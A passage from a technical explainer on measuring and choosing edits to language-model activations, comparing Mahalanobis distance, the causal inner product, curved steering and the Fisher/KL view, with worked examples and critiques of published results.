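| diag(4, 1) | [[1.407, 0.145], [0.578, 1.291]] | 0.605 | 1.164 |

Both matrices produce the target covariance exactly. Which one is the smaller edit depends on the metric, and the difference is about 13% either way. The first matrix moves the point (1, 0) to (1.366, 0.366) and the second moves it to (1.407, 0.578), so the two edits give the same text different representations. The two solutions would be the same if M and both covariances had the same principal axes, so in this example, setting M to the inverse covariance of either class would give the same edit as Euclidean distance.

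MiMiC can also be interpreted as a solution to *optimal transport*, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. If both classes are normally distributed and the cost is squared Euclidean distance, MiMiC's map is the optimal way to move the source distribution onto the target. Singh and colleagues remark that the transport cost can use any metric, but they don't test another one. Real representations aren't exactly normal, so MiMiC matches the target's mean and covariance but not its full distribution.

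One of MiMiC's guarantees holds for any metric. Representations can cluster by gender even when their class means are equal, so that a biography's nearest neighbors are mostly of the same gender. Singh and colleagues prove that after MiMiC, the average squared distance between two representations is the same whether they come from the same class or from different classes. The proof uses only equal means and covariances, so it applies to both matrices in the table.

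The experiments compare the two conditions under the same Euclidean metric. A classifier that predicted professions from Llama-2-7B representations of short biographies had a gap of 0.143 between genders in its true positive rate. Matching means reduced the gap to 0.139, and matching covariances as well reduced it to 0.085, while accuracy went from 78.6% to 78.3%. Among a biography's 128 nearest neighbors, the share with the same gender fell to about 52%, the level expected by chance.

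To reduce toxic text, the edit changed GPT-2 Large's current representation whenever it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. The share of toxic continuations fell from 25% to 16% with mean matching and to 9% with MiMiC. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with mean matching and to 30.7 with MiMiC. MiMiC's stricter condition therefore reduced toxicity more, with some loss of fluency.

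### Using Mahalanobis distance as a limit on steering

Mahalanobis distance can also set an upper limit on an edit. Steering commonly adds the same multiple of a steering vector to every token, which is too much for some representations and too little for others. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses the strength separately for each token and layer, taking the largest multiple of the difference in means that keeps the representation within the normal range of the target class.

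To find this range, they sort prompts by whether the model shows the target behavior without steering, and collect the representation of each prompt's last token. They use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions of greatest variance, and keep enough of them to cover 40% of the variance. In this smaller space they compute the Mahalanobis distance of each target-class example from the class mean, and set the limit at the 95th percentile. Along the steering vector v, the squared distance of x + αv from the class mean is a quadratic function of α, so they can find the largest permitted strength with the quadratic formula. If no strength brings the representation within the limit, they choose the one that gets closest.

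This rule can produce large edits. If the covariance is again [[4, 2], [2, 2]], the target mean is (4, 2) and the representation is at (0, 0), then v = (4, 2). At strength α, the Mahalanobis distance from the target mean is 2|α − 1|. In a two-dimensional normal distribution, 95% of points lie within a distance of 2.45 from the mean. The largest permitted strength is therefore about 2.2, which moves the representation past the target mean to the 95% boundary on the far side.

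Vogels and colleagues compared In-Distribution Steering with three other methods on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. One was MERA, by Hedström and colleagues, which adds just enough of v to bring the dot product v·x up to a threshold. This is the Euclidean-nearest edit for a probe equal to v. The other two added v at fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5. On seven tasks with single-token answers, In-Distribution Steering had the best average rank, 1.67, against 1.93 for MERA and 2.52 for the better fixed strength.

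In-Distribution Steering also did best at eliciting the target behavior in longer texts. Averaged over three tasks, it corrected 43–64% of the answers that had lacked the behavior, depending on the model, compared with 26–41% for a fixed strength of 1. MERA's output sometimes collapsed into repeated words, and its average perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B was 11.9, compared with 4.6 for In-Distribution Steering.

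These results are weaker evidence about the metric than they might seem. All four methods use the difference in means as their direction. Vogels and colleagues calibrated MERA's threshold on a spam-filtering dataset, so MERA's collapse on other tasks may come from a badly placed threshold. On Gemma-2-2B, In-Distribution Steering also used larger average strengths per layer and token (0.12–0.33) than steering at the fixed strength of 1 (0.08), which could explain part of its advantage. In all six models, its text had a higher average perplexity than text steered at the fixed strength. Isolating the effect of the distance would require the same method with a Euclidean limit, which the main comparison doesn't include.

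An edit that stays within the limit can still do harm. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, In-Distribution Steering reduced the number of correct answers by 28% in one Qwen model and by 49% in another. Steering at the fixed strength of 1.5 reduced it by 3% in the first model and raised it slightly in the second.

### Replacing the ellipsoid with a curve

The points at a given Mahalanobis distance from the mean form an ellipsoid, which describes some data poorly. In several language models, the representations of the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. The mean is the center of the circle, so the center has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no day lies there. A straight path from Tuesday to Friday passes close to the center. If the days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the path's midpoint would be 22% of the radius from the center. No fixed metric solves this problem,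 because the shortest path under any fixed metric is a straight line.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried steering along the circle instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the representations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through these averages. They did the same with months, and with letters and people's ages, which lie on open curves. To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the model's representation with each of 50 points in turn, either along the curve or along the straight line between the same two ends.

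Steering along the curve moved probability smoothly through the days in between. On the straight path, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve through the model's normal predictions and added up how far the predictions strayed from it along each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across the four tasks, the total was about 2.8 times as large for straight paths as for curved ones.

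The curve in the representations also matched the curve in the predictions. For months, distances along the prediction curve correlated at 0.89 with distances along the representation curve, but at 0.53 with straight-line distances between representations. For ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36. Wurgaft and colleagues then searched for representations that would make the predictions follow their curve. The resulting paths bent in much the same way as the data. For weekdays, the curve fitted to the data explained 77% of the variation in these paths, and the straight line explained 42%. The match was weaker for ages, at 47% and 24%.

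They describe all this as a choice of metric. Steering along the data corresponds to a density-based metric, which multiplies the identity matrix by a factor that is small where representations are common and large where they are rare. Mahalanobis distance instead uses the same matrix everywhere but weights directions differently. Because the density-based metric weights all directions equally at any single point, the most efficient very small edit for raising a probe's score is still to move along the probe. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, which changes the direction of even the smallest edit, the density-based metric departs from Euclidean distance on long edits, where it changes the route.

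The two paths that Wurgaft and colleagues compared end at the same point, so the curve has an advantage only in the partial edits along the way. They also knew the order of the days and ages in advance, and the concept was itself the answer to the question. They say it remains to be tested whether concepts such as refusal or flattery, which show up in whole passages of text, have a geometry that one could fit this way.

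*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a curved edit to change a model's behavior. It maps each representation to a set of quadratic or cubic features with kernel PCA, adds the difference between the class means in this feature space, and maps the result back to an ordinary representation. A straight step in feature space becomes a curved step among the representations, and its length and direction depend on the starting point. The method then adds back, unchanged, the part of the representation that the features don't capture.

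In tests on Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, the curved edit had a larger effect than the straight edit (adding the difference in means) in 10 of 16 comparisons, a smaller effect in 5 and the same effect in 1. In the Llama model, the curved edit raised the probability of power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions by 47 percentage points, against 16 for the straight edit. But it was far worse at making the same model write rudely (a gain of 26 points out of 100, against 86). On Phi-3.5-mini, the straight edit moved the multiple-choice answers by less than 3 points, so some of the large differences there may come from a weak baseline. The results table covers only the strength of the target behavior, and a stronger effect isn't evidence that the edit changed everything else less.

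Raval and colleagues also directly test whether the representations are curved. They train neural networks that compress representations into a few numbers, then divide the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed versions. For four concepts, this ratio was often far above 1. But the ratio also depends on how much the network shrinks distances when compressing. If it halved every distance, the ratio would be 2 even for a flat surface.

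### Arguments for and against distances based on data

The main argument for Mahalanobis distance is that a model's later layers learned to process the representations that occur in training. Nobody knows how the layers will behave on representations far from the training ones, but the collapse of heavily steered text suggests that they often behave badly. Unlike Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance also gives the same edit whatever units the coordinates are measured in.

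Some evidence suggests that the spread of the data matters for steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) projects the representations of two classes onto the line through their means and measures how far apart the classes are relative to the variation within them. Across 36 datasets, this measure was correlated with how well steering worked and how often it backfired. When the classes overlap heavily, a single added vector moves many examples by the wrong amount. But the measure uses only the variances along one line, so the result doesn't show that a full covariance matrix would help.

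The covariance matrix is hard to estimate. For representations with 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Suppose we estimate the covariance of normally distributed representations from 10,000 texts. The squared Mahalanobis distance of those texts from their mean will average about 4,100, with a 95th percentile of about 4,200. But new texts from the same source will average about 6,900, so a limit fitted to the original texts would wrongly reject practically all of the new ones.

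This is why Vogels and colleagues reduce the dimensions first. In their tests, In-Distribution Steering worked best when the retained directions covered 30–42% of the variance, and they attribute the decline beyond that to unreliable distances. But PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, where Mahalanobis distance allows the largest moves. The low-variance directions, where it would be strictest, are left out of the distance, so the steering vector can move a representation along them without limit. Singh and colleagues made a similar reduction, from 4,096 dimensions to 768, before fitting MiMiC to Llama-2-7B.

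Modelling the covariance may also be unnecessary in a well-chosen small subspace. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for whether an answer is correct. They used the labels to find a subspace with a few dimensions, then compared simple rules inside it. A rule based on Mahalanobis distance and one based on Euclidean distance to the two class means both scored within 0.02 of a linear probe, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding dimensions lowered the score, which on GPT-2 fell from 0.76 with 3 dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

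Sadeghi and Becker, by contrast, found that covariance-adjusted probes detected concepts much better than the difference in means. The two results, which both concern detection rather than steering, are compatible because a subspace chosen using the labels can already exclude much of the noise that a covariance matrix would cancel.

Even with a better covariance estimate, the variance along a direction doesn't measure how much that direction matters. Suppose that half of the texts in a dataset are in English and half in French, that the two groups' means are 10 units apart along some direction, and that each group has a standard deviation of 1 along it. The total variance is then 26, so moving an English text to the French mean has a squared Mahalanobis size of 100/26, or about 3.8. Moving the same text 2 units along a direction that has a standard deviation of 1 and that every later layer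 ignores has a squared size of 4. By this measure, changing the language is the smaller edit. Using the covariance within each language would raise the first figure to 100 and correct the ranking, but that choice requires already knowing that language matters.

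## The causal inner product and the output vocabulary

Mahalanobis distance depends on the texts used to estimate it, and it doesn't measure whether the model uses a direction. In their 2023 paper, Park and colleagues instead derived the geometry from the unembedding vectors of the model's vocabulary. An edit at the last layer affects the predictions only through its dot products with these vectors.

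### Why Euclidean angles mean little

Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A changes no prediction if the representations change to compensate, but it can change the angles between vectors. Suppose the unembedding vector of "queen" minus that of "king" is (1, 0), and that of "King" minus that of "king" is (0, 1), so the two differences form a right angle. With A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], they become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which form an angle of 45 degrees, though the model's predictions are the same. Making angles meaningful therefore requires choosing an inner product on grounds other than the model's predictions.

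### Concepts that can vary separately

Park and colleagues base their choice of metric on language. They define a concept as anything that can be changed in a word while leaving the rest alone. Going from "king" to "queen" changes gender, and going from "king" to "roi" changes language. Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values exists. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are all words. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because nothing can be both the French and the Russian version of a word.

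A concept has an *unembedding direction* w if the differences between paired word vectors all point along it, so that "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" differ only in length. Such a w is an exact probe because, if the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" (its logit minus that of "king") are a positive multiple of w·x for every representation x. A probe fitted to texts can pick up accidents of the data, such as French texts being mostly about men. The direction w avoids these accidents because it comes from the word vectors alone.

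Adding a steering direction v for gender should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king", or of any other pair of words that differ only in a concept separable from gender. Adding v changes the difference between two words' logits by the dot product of v with the difference between their unembedding vectors. So v must satisfy v·w > 0, where w is the unembedding direction of gender, and v·z = 0 for the unembedding direction z of every concept separable from gender.

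### From word directions to steering directions

Park and colleagues define a *causal inner product* as one under which separable concepts are perpendicular. A symmetric positive definite matrix K represents such an inner product if w'Kz = 0 whenever w and z are the unembedding directions of separable concepts. Park and colleagues prove that Kw is then the steering direction for the concept whose unembedding direction is w.

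This holds because the dot product of Kw with z is w'Kz, which is zero by definition, and the dot product of Kw with w is w'Kw, which is positive. If enough separable concepts exist, Kw is the only direction with these properties, up to its length. Llama-2-7B's representations have 4,096 numbers, so the theorem requires 4,095 concepts that are separable from gender and whose directions, together with w, span the whole space.

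This lets one build a steering vector from word pairs, without searching for prompts that differ only in gender. But a 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If a language has more than 4,096 concepts that are all separable from one another, no inner product can satisfy the definition exactly.

### Estimating the inner product from the vocabulary

One could in principle solve for K by measuring the directions of thousands of concepts, but Park and colleagues consider this infeasible and make an assumption instead. They draw a token uniformly at random from the vocabulary and call its unembedding vector γ. For the steering directions v₁ and v₂ of two separable concepts, they assume that the scores v₁·γ and v₂·γ are independent, though the proof only needs them to be uncorrelated. For example, knowing that a random word is French should help little in predicting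 whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies to the list of tokens, not to running text, where French and maleness might well be correlated.

Now take as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions, scale each direction w so that w'Kw = 1, and make the directions the columns of a matrix G. Being perpendicular under K means that G'KG is the identity. The steering directions are the columns of KG, so uncorrelated scores mean that G'K Cov(γ) KG is diagonal, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Combining the two conditions gives

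K⁻¹ = GG' and G' Cov(γ)⁻¹ G = D

for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries. If D is the identity, K equals Cov(γ)⁻¹, which anyone can compute from the model's weights.

Making every pair of concepts perpendicular does not determine D, which still has one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers. They set D to the identity, which gives the simple formula and scales the steering vectors Kw so that the logit changes each one causes have a variance of 1 across the vocabulary.

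This gap affects an edit only when the probe mixes several of the concepts in G. The two equations imply that, for each concept w in G, Cov(γ)⁻¹w equals Kw multiplied by the corresponding entry of D. For a single concept, the steering direction is therefore the same whatever D is, and the target for the probe score determines the length of the edit. When the probe mixes several concepts, D changes the proportions of the mixture.

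### The size of an edit

The inner product Cov(γ)⁻¹ applies to differences between unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues steer along Cov(γ)⁻¹w, and the smallest edit under a metric M points along M⁻¹w. The two directions match when M = Cov(γ), so Cov(γ) is the corresponding metric for edits.

Under this metric, the size of an edit v is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the logit changes it causes. The edit changes the logit of a token with unembedding vector γ by v·γ, and the variance of these changes is v'Cov(γ)v. An edit that raises every logit by 5 has size 0, while one that raises half of the logits by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 has size 1. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, write the same quantity as the Euclidean length of the vector of logit changes, after subtracting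 their mean, divided by the square root of the vocabulary size. Of all the edits that raise a probe's score by a given amount, Park and colleagues' edit is the smallest by this measure.

For the same probe w = (1, 0) and the same target of raising its score by 1, the formula gives the edit (1, −0.5) if Cov(γ) = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The table compares this edit with the Euclidean edit and with the Mahalanobis edit for data with covariance [[4, 2], [2, 2]].

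| Edit | Change | Squared Euclidean size | Squared Mahalanobis size | Variance of logit changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Causal | (1, −0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The Mahalanobis edit raises the second number, following a correlation in the texts. The causal edit lowers it to offset a correlation in the vocabulary, where tokens with a large first entry in their unembedding vector tend to have a large second entry too. Raising the first number increases the logits of those tokens, and lowering the second cancels part of the increase.

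Suppose a separable concept, such as English-to-French, has the unembedding direction (0.5, 1), which is perpendicular to w under Cov(γ)⁻¹. The causal edit changes the French score by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while the Euclidean edit raises it by 0.5 and the Mahalanobis edit raises it by 1. If the direction were (0, 1) instead, the Euclidean edit would not change the French score and the causal edit would lower it by 0.5.

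The causal edit therefore protects other concepts only if separable concepts are uncorrelated across tokens. In that case, two coordinates are correlated only because they mix concepts. Real vocabularies do not fit this assumption exactly. Park and colleagues point out that the tokens for the French words "bas" and "est" are also pieces of English words such as "basalt" and "estuary". The metric also gives every token the same weight, however unlikely the token is in the context.

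### Tests on Llama-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, using 27 concepts. They took 22 from a standard collection of word analogies and added four pairs of languages and a contrast between common and uncommon synonyms. For each concept, they averaged the differences within 4 to 63 pairs of words, such as "actor" and "actress".

To test whether the pairs share a direction, they left out one pair at a time, estimated the direction from the rest, and projected the missing pair's difference onto it. For every concept but one, the pairs lined up with the estimated direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". The directions also worked as probes. The French-to-Spanish direction separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias,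 while the male-to-female direction did not.

Under the estimated causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions mostly made sense, since verb forms overlapped with other verb forms and language pairs with other language pairs. Park and colleagues were surprised that the Euclidean inner product did almost as well in this model. They suggest that the initial weights or the training process may favor unembedding vectors that spread about equally in all directions. The causal inner product was still better in places. For example, the contrast between common and uncommon words overlapped heavily with many concepts separable from it under the Euclidean inner product, but much less under the causal one. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product failed to reflect the concepts' meanings, while the causal one still worked.

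For the steering test, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT write openings that should be followed by "king", such as "Long live the", and kept 15 for which Llama-2 ranked that word first. They added Cov(γ)⁻¹w to the last representation at strengths from 0 to 0.4. The male-to-female vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". The vector for capital letters raised the odds of "King" over "king" without changing those of "queen" over "king", and the French-to-Spanish vector changed neither. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word at strength 0.2, and "king" dropped out of the top five at 0.3.

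The 15 openings amount to one measurement, because an edit v at the last layer changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by v·(γ_queen − γ_king) whatever the opening. The experiment shows that the direction averaged over word pairs also fits this pair. It doesn't show that the metric helped, because it includes no edit along w itself. Such an edit would probably have worked too in Llama-2, where most concepts are also nearly perpendicular in the Euclidean sense. At strength 0.4, the five likeliest words after "Long live the" included "lady", "woman" and "women", so the edit favored feminine words even where they fit badly.

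### When the identity matrix does as well

Word pairs can't express every concept. Nguyen and Leng give the example of truthfulness, since no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Their method starts from pairs of prompts, such as a question with a correct answer and the same question with an incorrect one, and takes the differences δ between the two representations. They assume that these differences, after a linear map Ψ and rescaling to length one, scatter around the concept's direction in a bell-shaped pattern on the sphere. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the direction is then proportional to the sum of

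δ / ‖Ψδ‖

over all the pairs. They try the identity matrix as Ψ, which makes ‖Ψδ‖ the Euclidean length, and Cov(γ)^(1/2), which makes it the standard deviation of the logit changes.

They estimated directions for truthfulness from six question-and-answer examples, and for utility (which of two situations is more pleasant) from 20 to 1,000 pairs of scenarios. The two versions gave very similar directions, and both were close to the difference in means. To explain this, they looked at the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models, where the unembedding vectors vary by similar amounts in almost all directions, so Cov(γ) is close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

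Only limited conclusions follow from this, because the metric in their formula only sets the weight of each prompt pair. Both versions sum the same differences, so even a very different metric might not change the sum much. The nearest edit for a probe, cM⁻¹w/(w'M⁻¹w), is more sensitive to the metric, because M⁻¹ can rotate w.

Llama-2 also seems to be an unusually easy case. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, computed the vocabulary covariance for 18 newer models. The ratio of the largest variance to the smallest ranged from about 2,600 to 284,000. In eight models with reported shares, the top tenth of directions held 26–40% of the total variance and the bottom tenth only 1.5–2.6%. If the variance were equal in all directions, each share would be 10%. In models like these, the causal edit can differ a lot from the Euclidean one.

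### Right angles that whitening guarantees

A matrix like Cov(γ)⁻¹ makes unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular whether or not they stand for concepts. Whitening the unembedding vectors gives them a variance of 1 in each of n directions. The whitened vectors of two random tokens then have a squared length of about n and a dot product of typical size √n, so the cosine of the angle between them is typically around √n/n = 1/√n. With 4,096 dimensions that is 0.016, which puts the angle within about one degree of 90. The calculation gives the same result for concept directions built from lists of random words.

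Critics raised this objection in 2024 to both the causal inner product and a follow-up, by the group that proposed it, on hierarchies of concepts, such as mammals among animals. They repeated the follow-up's analysis with categories of unrelated objects, and again with random, untrained unembedding vectors, and found the same right angles in both cases. They also found joy perpendicular to sadness, though one might expect the two to point in opposite directions.

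According to the critics, the group responded with new results that used better shuffled controls on a large hierarchy of nouns, and argued that joy and sadness needn't be opposites because some contexts make both words more likely. The critics welcomed the controls but still worried about the second point, because if the two directions are perpendicular, steering away from sadness does nothing to favor "joy" over its neutral counterpart.

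The overlaps between related concepts are more informative than the right angles, but they need a control too. If the French-to-German and French-to-Spanish lists share the same French words, and the whitened word vectors are all perpendicular and equally long, the two directions have a cosine of 0.5 even if the vectors are random. Directions computed from lists of verb forms that share base verbs overlap for the same reason. A good control would replace each word with a random one, using the same replacement in every list, and check whether the overlaps remain.

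Park and colleagues check their independence assumption by plotting the steering scores of all 32,000 tokens for male-to-female and English-to-French, and find no correlation. But the covariance of these scores is w'Cov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹z, which simplifies to w'Cov(γ)⁻¹z, the causal inner product. The check therefore repeats the test for right angles and passes whenever that test does.

The right angles can still be useful for steering. If v·z is close to zero, the edit barely changes the concept with direction z, even if whitening would also have brought v·z close to zero for a meaningless z. The objection is to treating right angles as evidence that the inner product has captured how concepts relate to one another.

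### The same question for two later studies

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, define an "atomic inner product" on the representations themselves. They model each representation as a weighted sum of a few basic vectors, called atoms, and choose the inner product that makes the atoms perpendicular and equally long. If the atoms are the columns of a matrix A, this inner product has the matrix (AA')⁻¹. For each layer, they estimate this matrix by averaging xx' over 100,000 representations x of Wikipedia text and inverting the result. The estimate is correct up to scale if the weights of different atoms are uncorrelated and all have the same mean square, with correlation measured about zero rather than about the mean.

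As a metric for edits, the atomic inner product is nearly the same as Mahalanobis distance, and identical if the representations have mean zero. In the two-number example with mean zero, it gives the edit (1, 0.5), whose side effect has the opposite sign to the causal edit's. The atomic inner product whitens the representations, whereas the causal one whitens the vocabulary.

To support the new atomic inner product, Hu and colleagues measured the angles between the representations of 128 random entities from Wikidata, a database of facts, in three models. The Euclidean angles were consistently away from 90 degrees because the representations share a dominant direction. Under the atomic inner product, the angles centered close to 90 degrees, and the most similar pairs were still mostly related in meaning.

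Whitening produces this centering in almost any data, as the calculation above shows. The test doesn't compare the concepts with shuffled or random vectors, so it can't show that the right angles are specific to real concepts. The similar pairs are better evidence, but they might also appear under the Euclidean inner product once the average representation is subtracted. Hu and colleagues also built a score for how distinguishable a set of atoms is. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and method, sets with higher scores tended to have atoms with clearer meanings (a rank correlation of 0.71). This would favor the atomic inner product only if a Euclidean version of the score predicted clarity less well.

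In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied Cov(γ)⁻¹ to eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance. They built directions for three other concepts and all 28 pairs of languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They found that most pairs of directions without a language in common were nearly perpendicular. They acknowledge that this "can arise in high-dimensional spaces after whitening" and focus on the exceptions, which tend to follow known similarities between languages.

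Focusing on the exceptions is sensible, but Marinov and colleagues make the comparison with random pairs only for the word-pair projections, not for the overlaps between concepts. Related languages may also overlap because they spell words alike and so share tokens. Marinov and colleagues don't think such artifacts explain everything, since the pattern held across many language pairs and all three models.

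They also report that the four languages of a family form a tetrahedron, but almost any four points in a space with thousands of dimensions do, because they rarely lie in one plane. In a steering test, adding the directions shifted the odds between word pairs as intended, but gave only limited control over the text the models wrote.

### Replacing the eigenvectors with random ones

Acharya and colleagues tested whether the causal geometry helps transfer a concept vector from one language to another. Their test included the kind of control that the angle studies lack. The standard method finds the rotation that best matches the two sets of representations. Their variant whitens both sets with the vocabulary covariance, rotates, and then undoes the whitening.

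A covariance matrix consists of directions (its eigenvectors) and a variance along each (its eigenvalues). The control keeps the true variances but assigns them to random directions. If the causal geometry matters, the true directions should do better. The comparison covered 17 models and four language pairs, for 68 combinations.

| Covariance used for whitening | Wins against plain rotation | Average gain |
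|---|---|---|
| True eigenvectors | 50.3% | 0.0009 |
| Random eigenvectors | 51.0% | 0.0010 |

The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.95), and leaving out the pair with English gave a similar result. Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from shrinking the high-variance directions, whatever they are. But whitening of either kind hardly helped, with wins near 50% and small gains.

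The experiment covers only the transfer of concept vectors between languages. It doesn't edit a running model, so it doesn't test whether Cov(γ)⁻¹w steers better than w or has fewer side effects. Park and colleagues' predictions are about the odds between word pairs at the last layer, and they don't depend on whether two languages line up after whitening. One could easily apply the same control to steering by building the edit with random eigenvectors and the true variances, then comparing the changes in separable concepts.

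### Where concept directions lie

While running these tests, Acharya and colleagues took the differences in means for 27 concepts, using word pairs from Park and colleagues, and measured how much of each vector lay along the high-variance directions of the vocabulary covariance. In all 17 models, the vectors leaned towards the low-variance directions. Random vectors also do so by this measure, so it is fairer to compare the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. The concept vectors leaned further than these in 13 of the 17 models, the exceptions being two small Llama models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

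By contrast, differences between the unembedding vectors of paired words leaned towards the high-variance directions in the four models where Acharya and colleagues compared them with random word pairs. The differences for random pairs leaned slightly away from those directions.

The causal inner product predicts this kind of contrast. Multiplying w by Cov(γ)⁻¹ divides its component along each eigenvector by the variance in that direction, so the steering direction always leans more towards the low-variance directions than w does. The match is only qualitative, since many other relations between the two directions would produce it. A stricter test would compare the difference in means directly with Cov(γ)⁻¹w for the same concept. The pattern does mean that, in most of these models, steering along the difference in means at the last layer spreads the logits less than adding a random vector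 of the same length.

Acharya and colleagues also tested steering. They took two parts of each concept vector, one along the tenth of the vocabulary's directions with the highest variance and one along the tenth with the lowest. They added one part or the other at four middle-to-late layers of five models and measured perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages. In Llama-3.1-8B at strength 5, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 383% and the low-variance part by 223%. In Gemma-2-2B at strength 20, the increases were 4.8% and 1.8%.

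Of the 30 combinations of model and strength, Acharya and colleagues kept the 13 in which neither part raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. Seven of these showed a significant difference, and in all seven the high-variance part did more damage. They acknowledge choosing the cutoff after seeing the results, and the seven cases come from only four models. The finding fits the idea that Cov(γ) measures something about how much damage an edit does, even at layers where the unembedding vectors don't act directly. But an edit can also do little damage to fluency because it has little effect, and the researchers say they haven't tested whether steering only along the low-variance directions changes the concept as strongly.

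## Measuring an edit by the change in the model's predictions

Several methods from 2026 measure an edit by how much it changes the predicted probabilities, so likely tokens get more weight than they do under the causal inner product, which weights all tokens equally.

### From KL divergence to the Fisher metric

The usual measure is *KL divergence*. If the model gives token y the probability p(y) before an edit and q(y) after it, the divergence is

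KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and the logarithm is the natural one. KL divergence is zero if the two predictions are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally gives a different number.

At the last layer, an edit v adds v·γ to the logit of the token with unembedding vector γ. Call this logit change s. The token's new probability is its old one times eˢ, divided by the average of eˢ over the old prediction. Substituting this into the definition gives

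KL(p‖q) = log E_p[eˢ] − E_p[s]

where E_p is the average with each token weighted by its old probability. If the logit changes are small, eˢ is close to 1 + s + s²/2. The terms in s then cancel, and what remains is half the variance of s:

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ v'Cov_p(γ)v

The matrix Cov_p(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors for tokens drawn from the model's prediction p. It is the Fisher metric at the last layer. Swapping p and q gives the same approximation.

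The metric behind the causal inner product is the Fisher metric when the model assigns every token the same probability. In a model without output biases, this happens at x = 0, where every logit is zero, but representations of real text are far from this point.

The approximation is accurate only for small edits. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, and an edit makes them equally likely. The approximation puts the divergence at 0.024, but the exact value is 0.685. When the model is confident, the Fisher metric assigns a small divergence to almost any edit, because it doesn't account for how much faster the divergence grows once the prediction starts to change. Entesari and colleagues point out that neither the divergence nor its approximation is an upper bound on the other.

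### An example with three tokens

Park and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with the context "He is my", which the model might continue with "father", "mother" or "friend". Suppose these are the only tokens, with unembedding vectors (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The goal is to make "father" and "mother" equally likely.

These probabilities imply the representation x = (−0.896, 0.203). The log-odds of "mother" over "father" are twice the first number, so w = (1, 0) works as a probe, and the edit has to raise the first number by 0.896. The second number sets the logit of "friend", and how the edit changes it depends on the metric.

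The Euclidean edit doesn't change the second number. Neither does the causal edit, because the two entries of the unembedding vectors are uncorrelated when every token counts equally. Both edits therefore keep the logit of "friend" the same, but they raise its probability. The logit of "father" falls by as much as the logit of "mother" rises, and "father" was much more likely to begin with, so the combined probability of those two words falls.

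| Edit | Change | father | mother | friend | KL(old‖new) | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Euclidean and causal | (0.896, 0) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.212 | 0.236 |
| One Fisher step | (0.896, −0.640) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.206 | 0.278 |
| Smallest KL(old‖new) | (0.896, −0.357) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.198 | 0.250 |

The edit with the smallest KL(old‖new) lowers the second number just enough to keep "friend" at 0.30. The edit computed from the Fisher metric at the starting point lowers that number too far, because the metric changes along the way. Finding the best edit requires taking small steps and recomputing the metric after each.

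The edits differ little in divergence because most of the divergence comes from the intended change. Any edit that makes "father" and "mother" equally likely has a divergence of at least 0.198, and the Euclidean edit's divergence is 0.014 above that minimum.

### Dual steering

Park and colleagues find the edit with the smallest KL(old‖new) by tracking φ(x), the average unembedding vector under the current prediction. In the example, φ starts at (−0.5, 0.3), where the first entry is the probability of "mother" minus that of "father" and the second is the probability of "friend".

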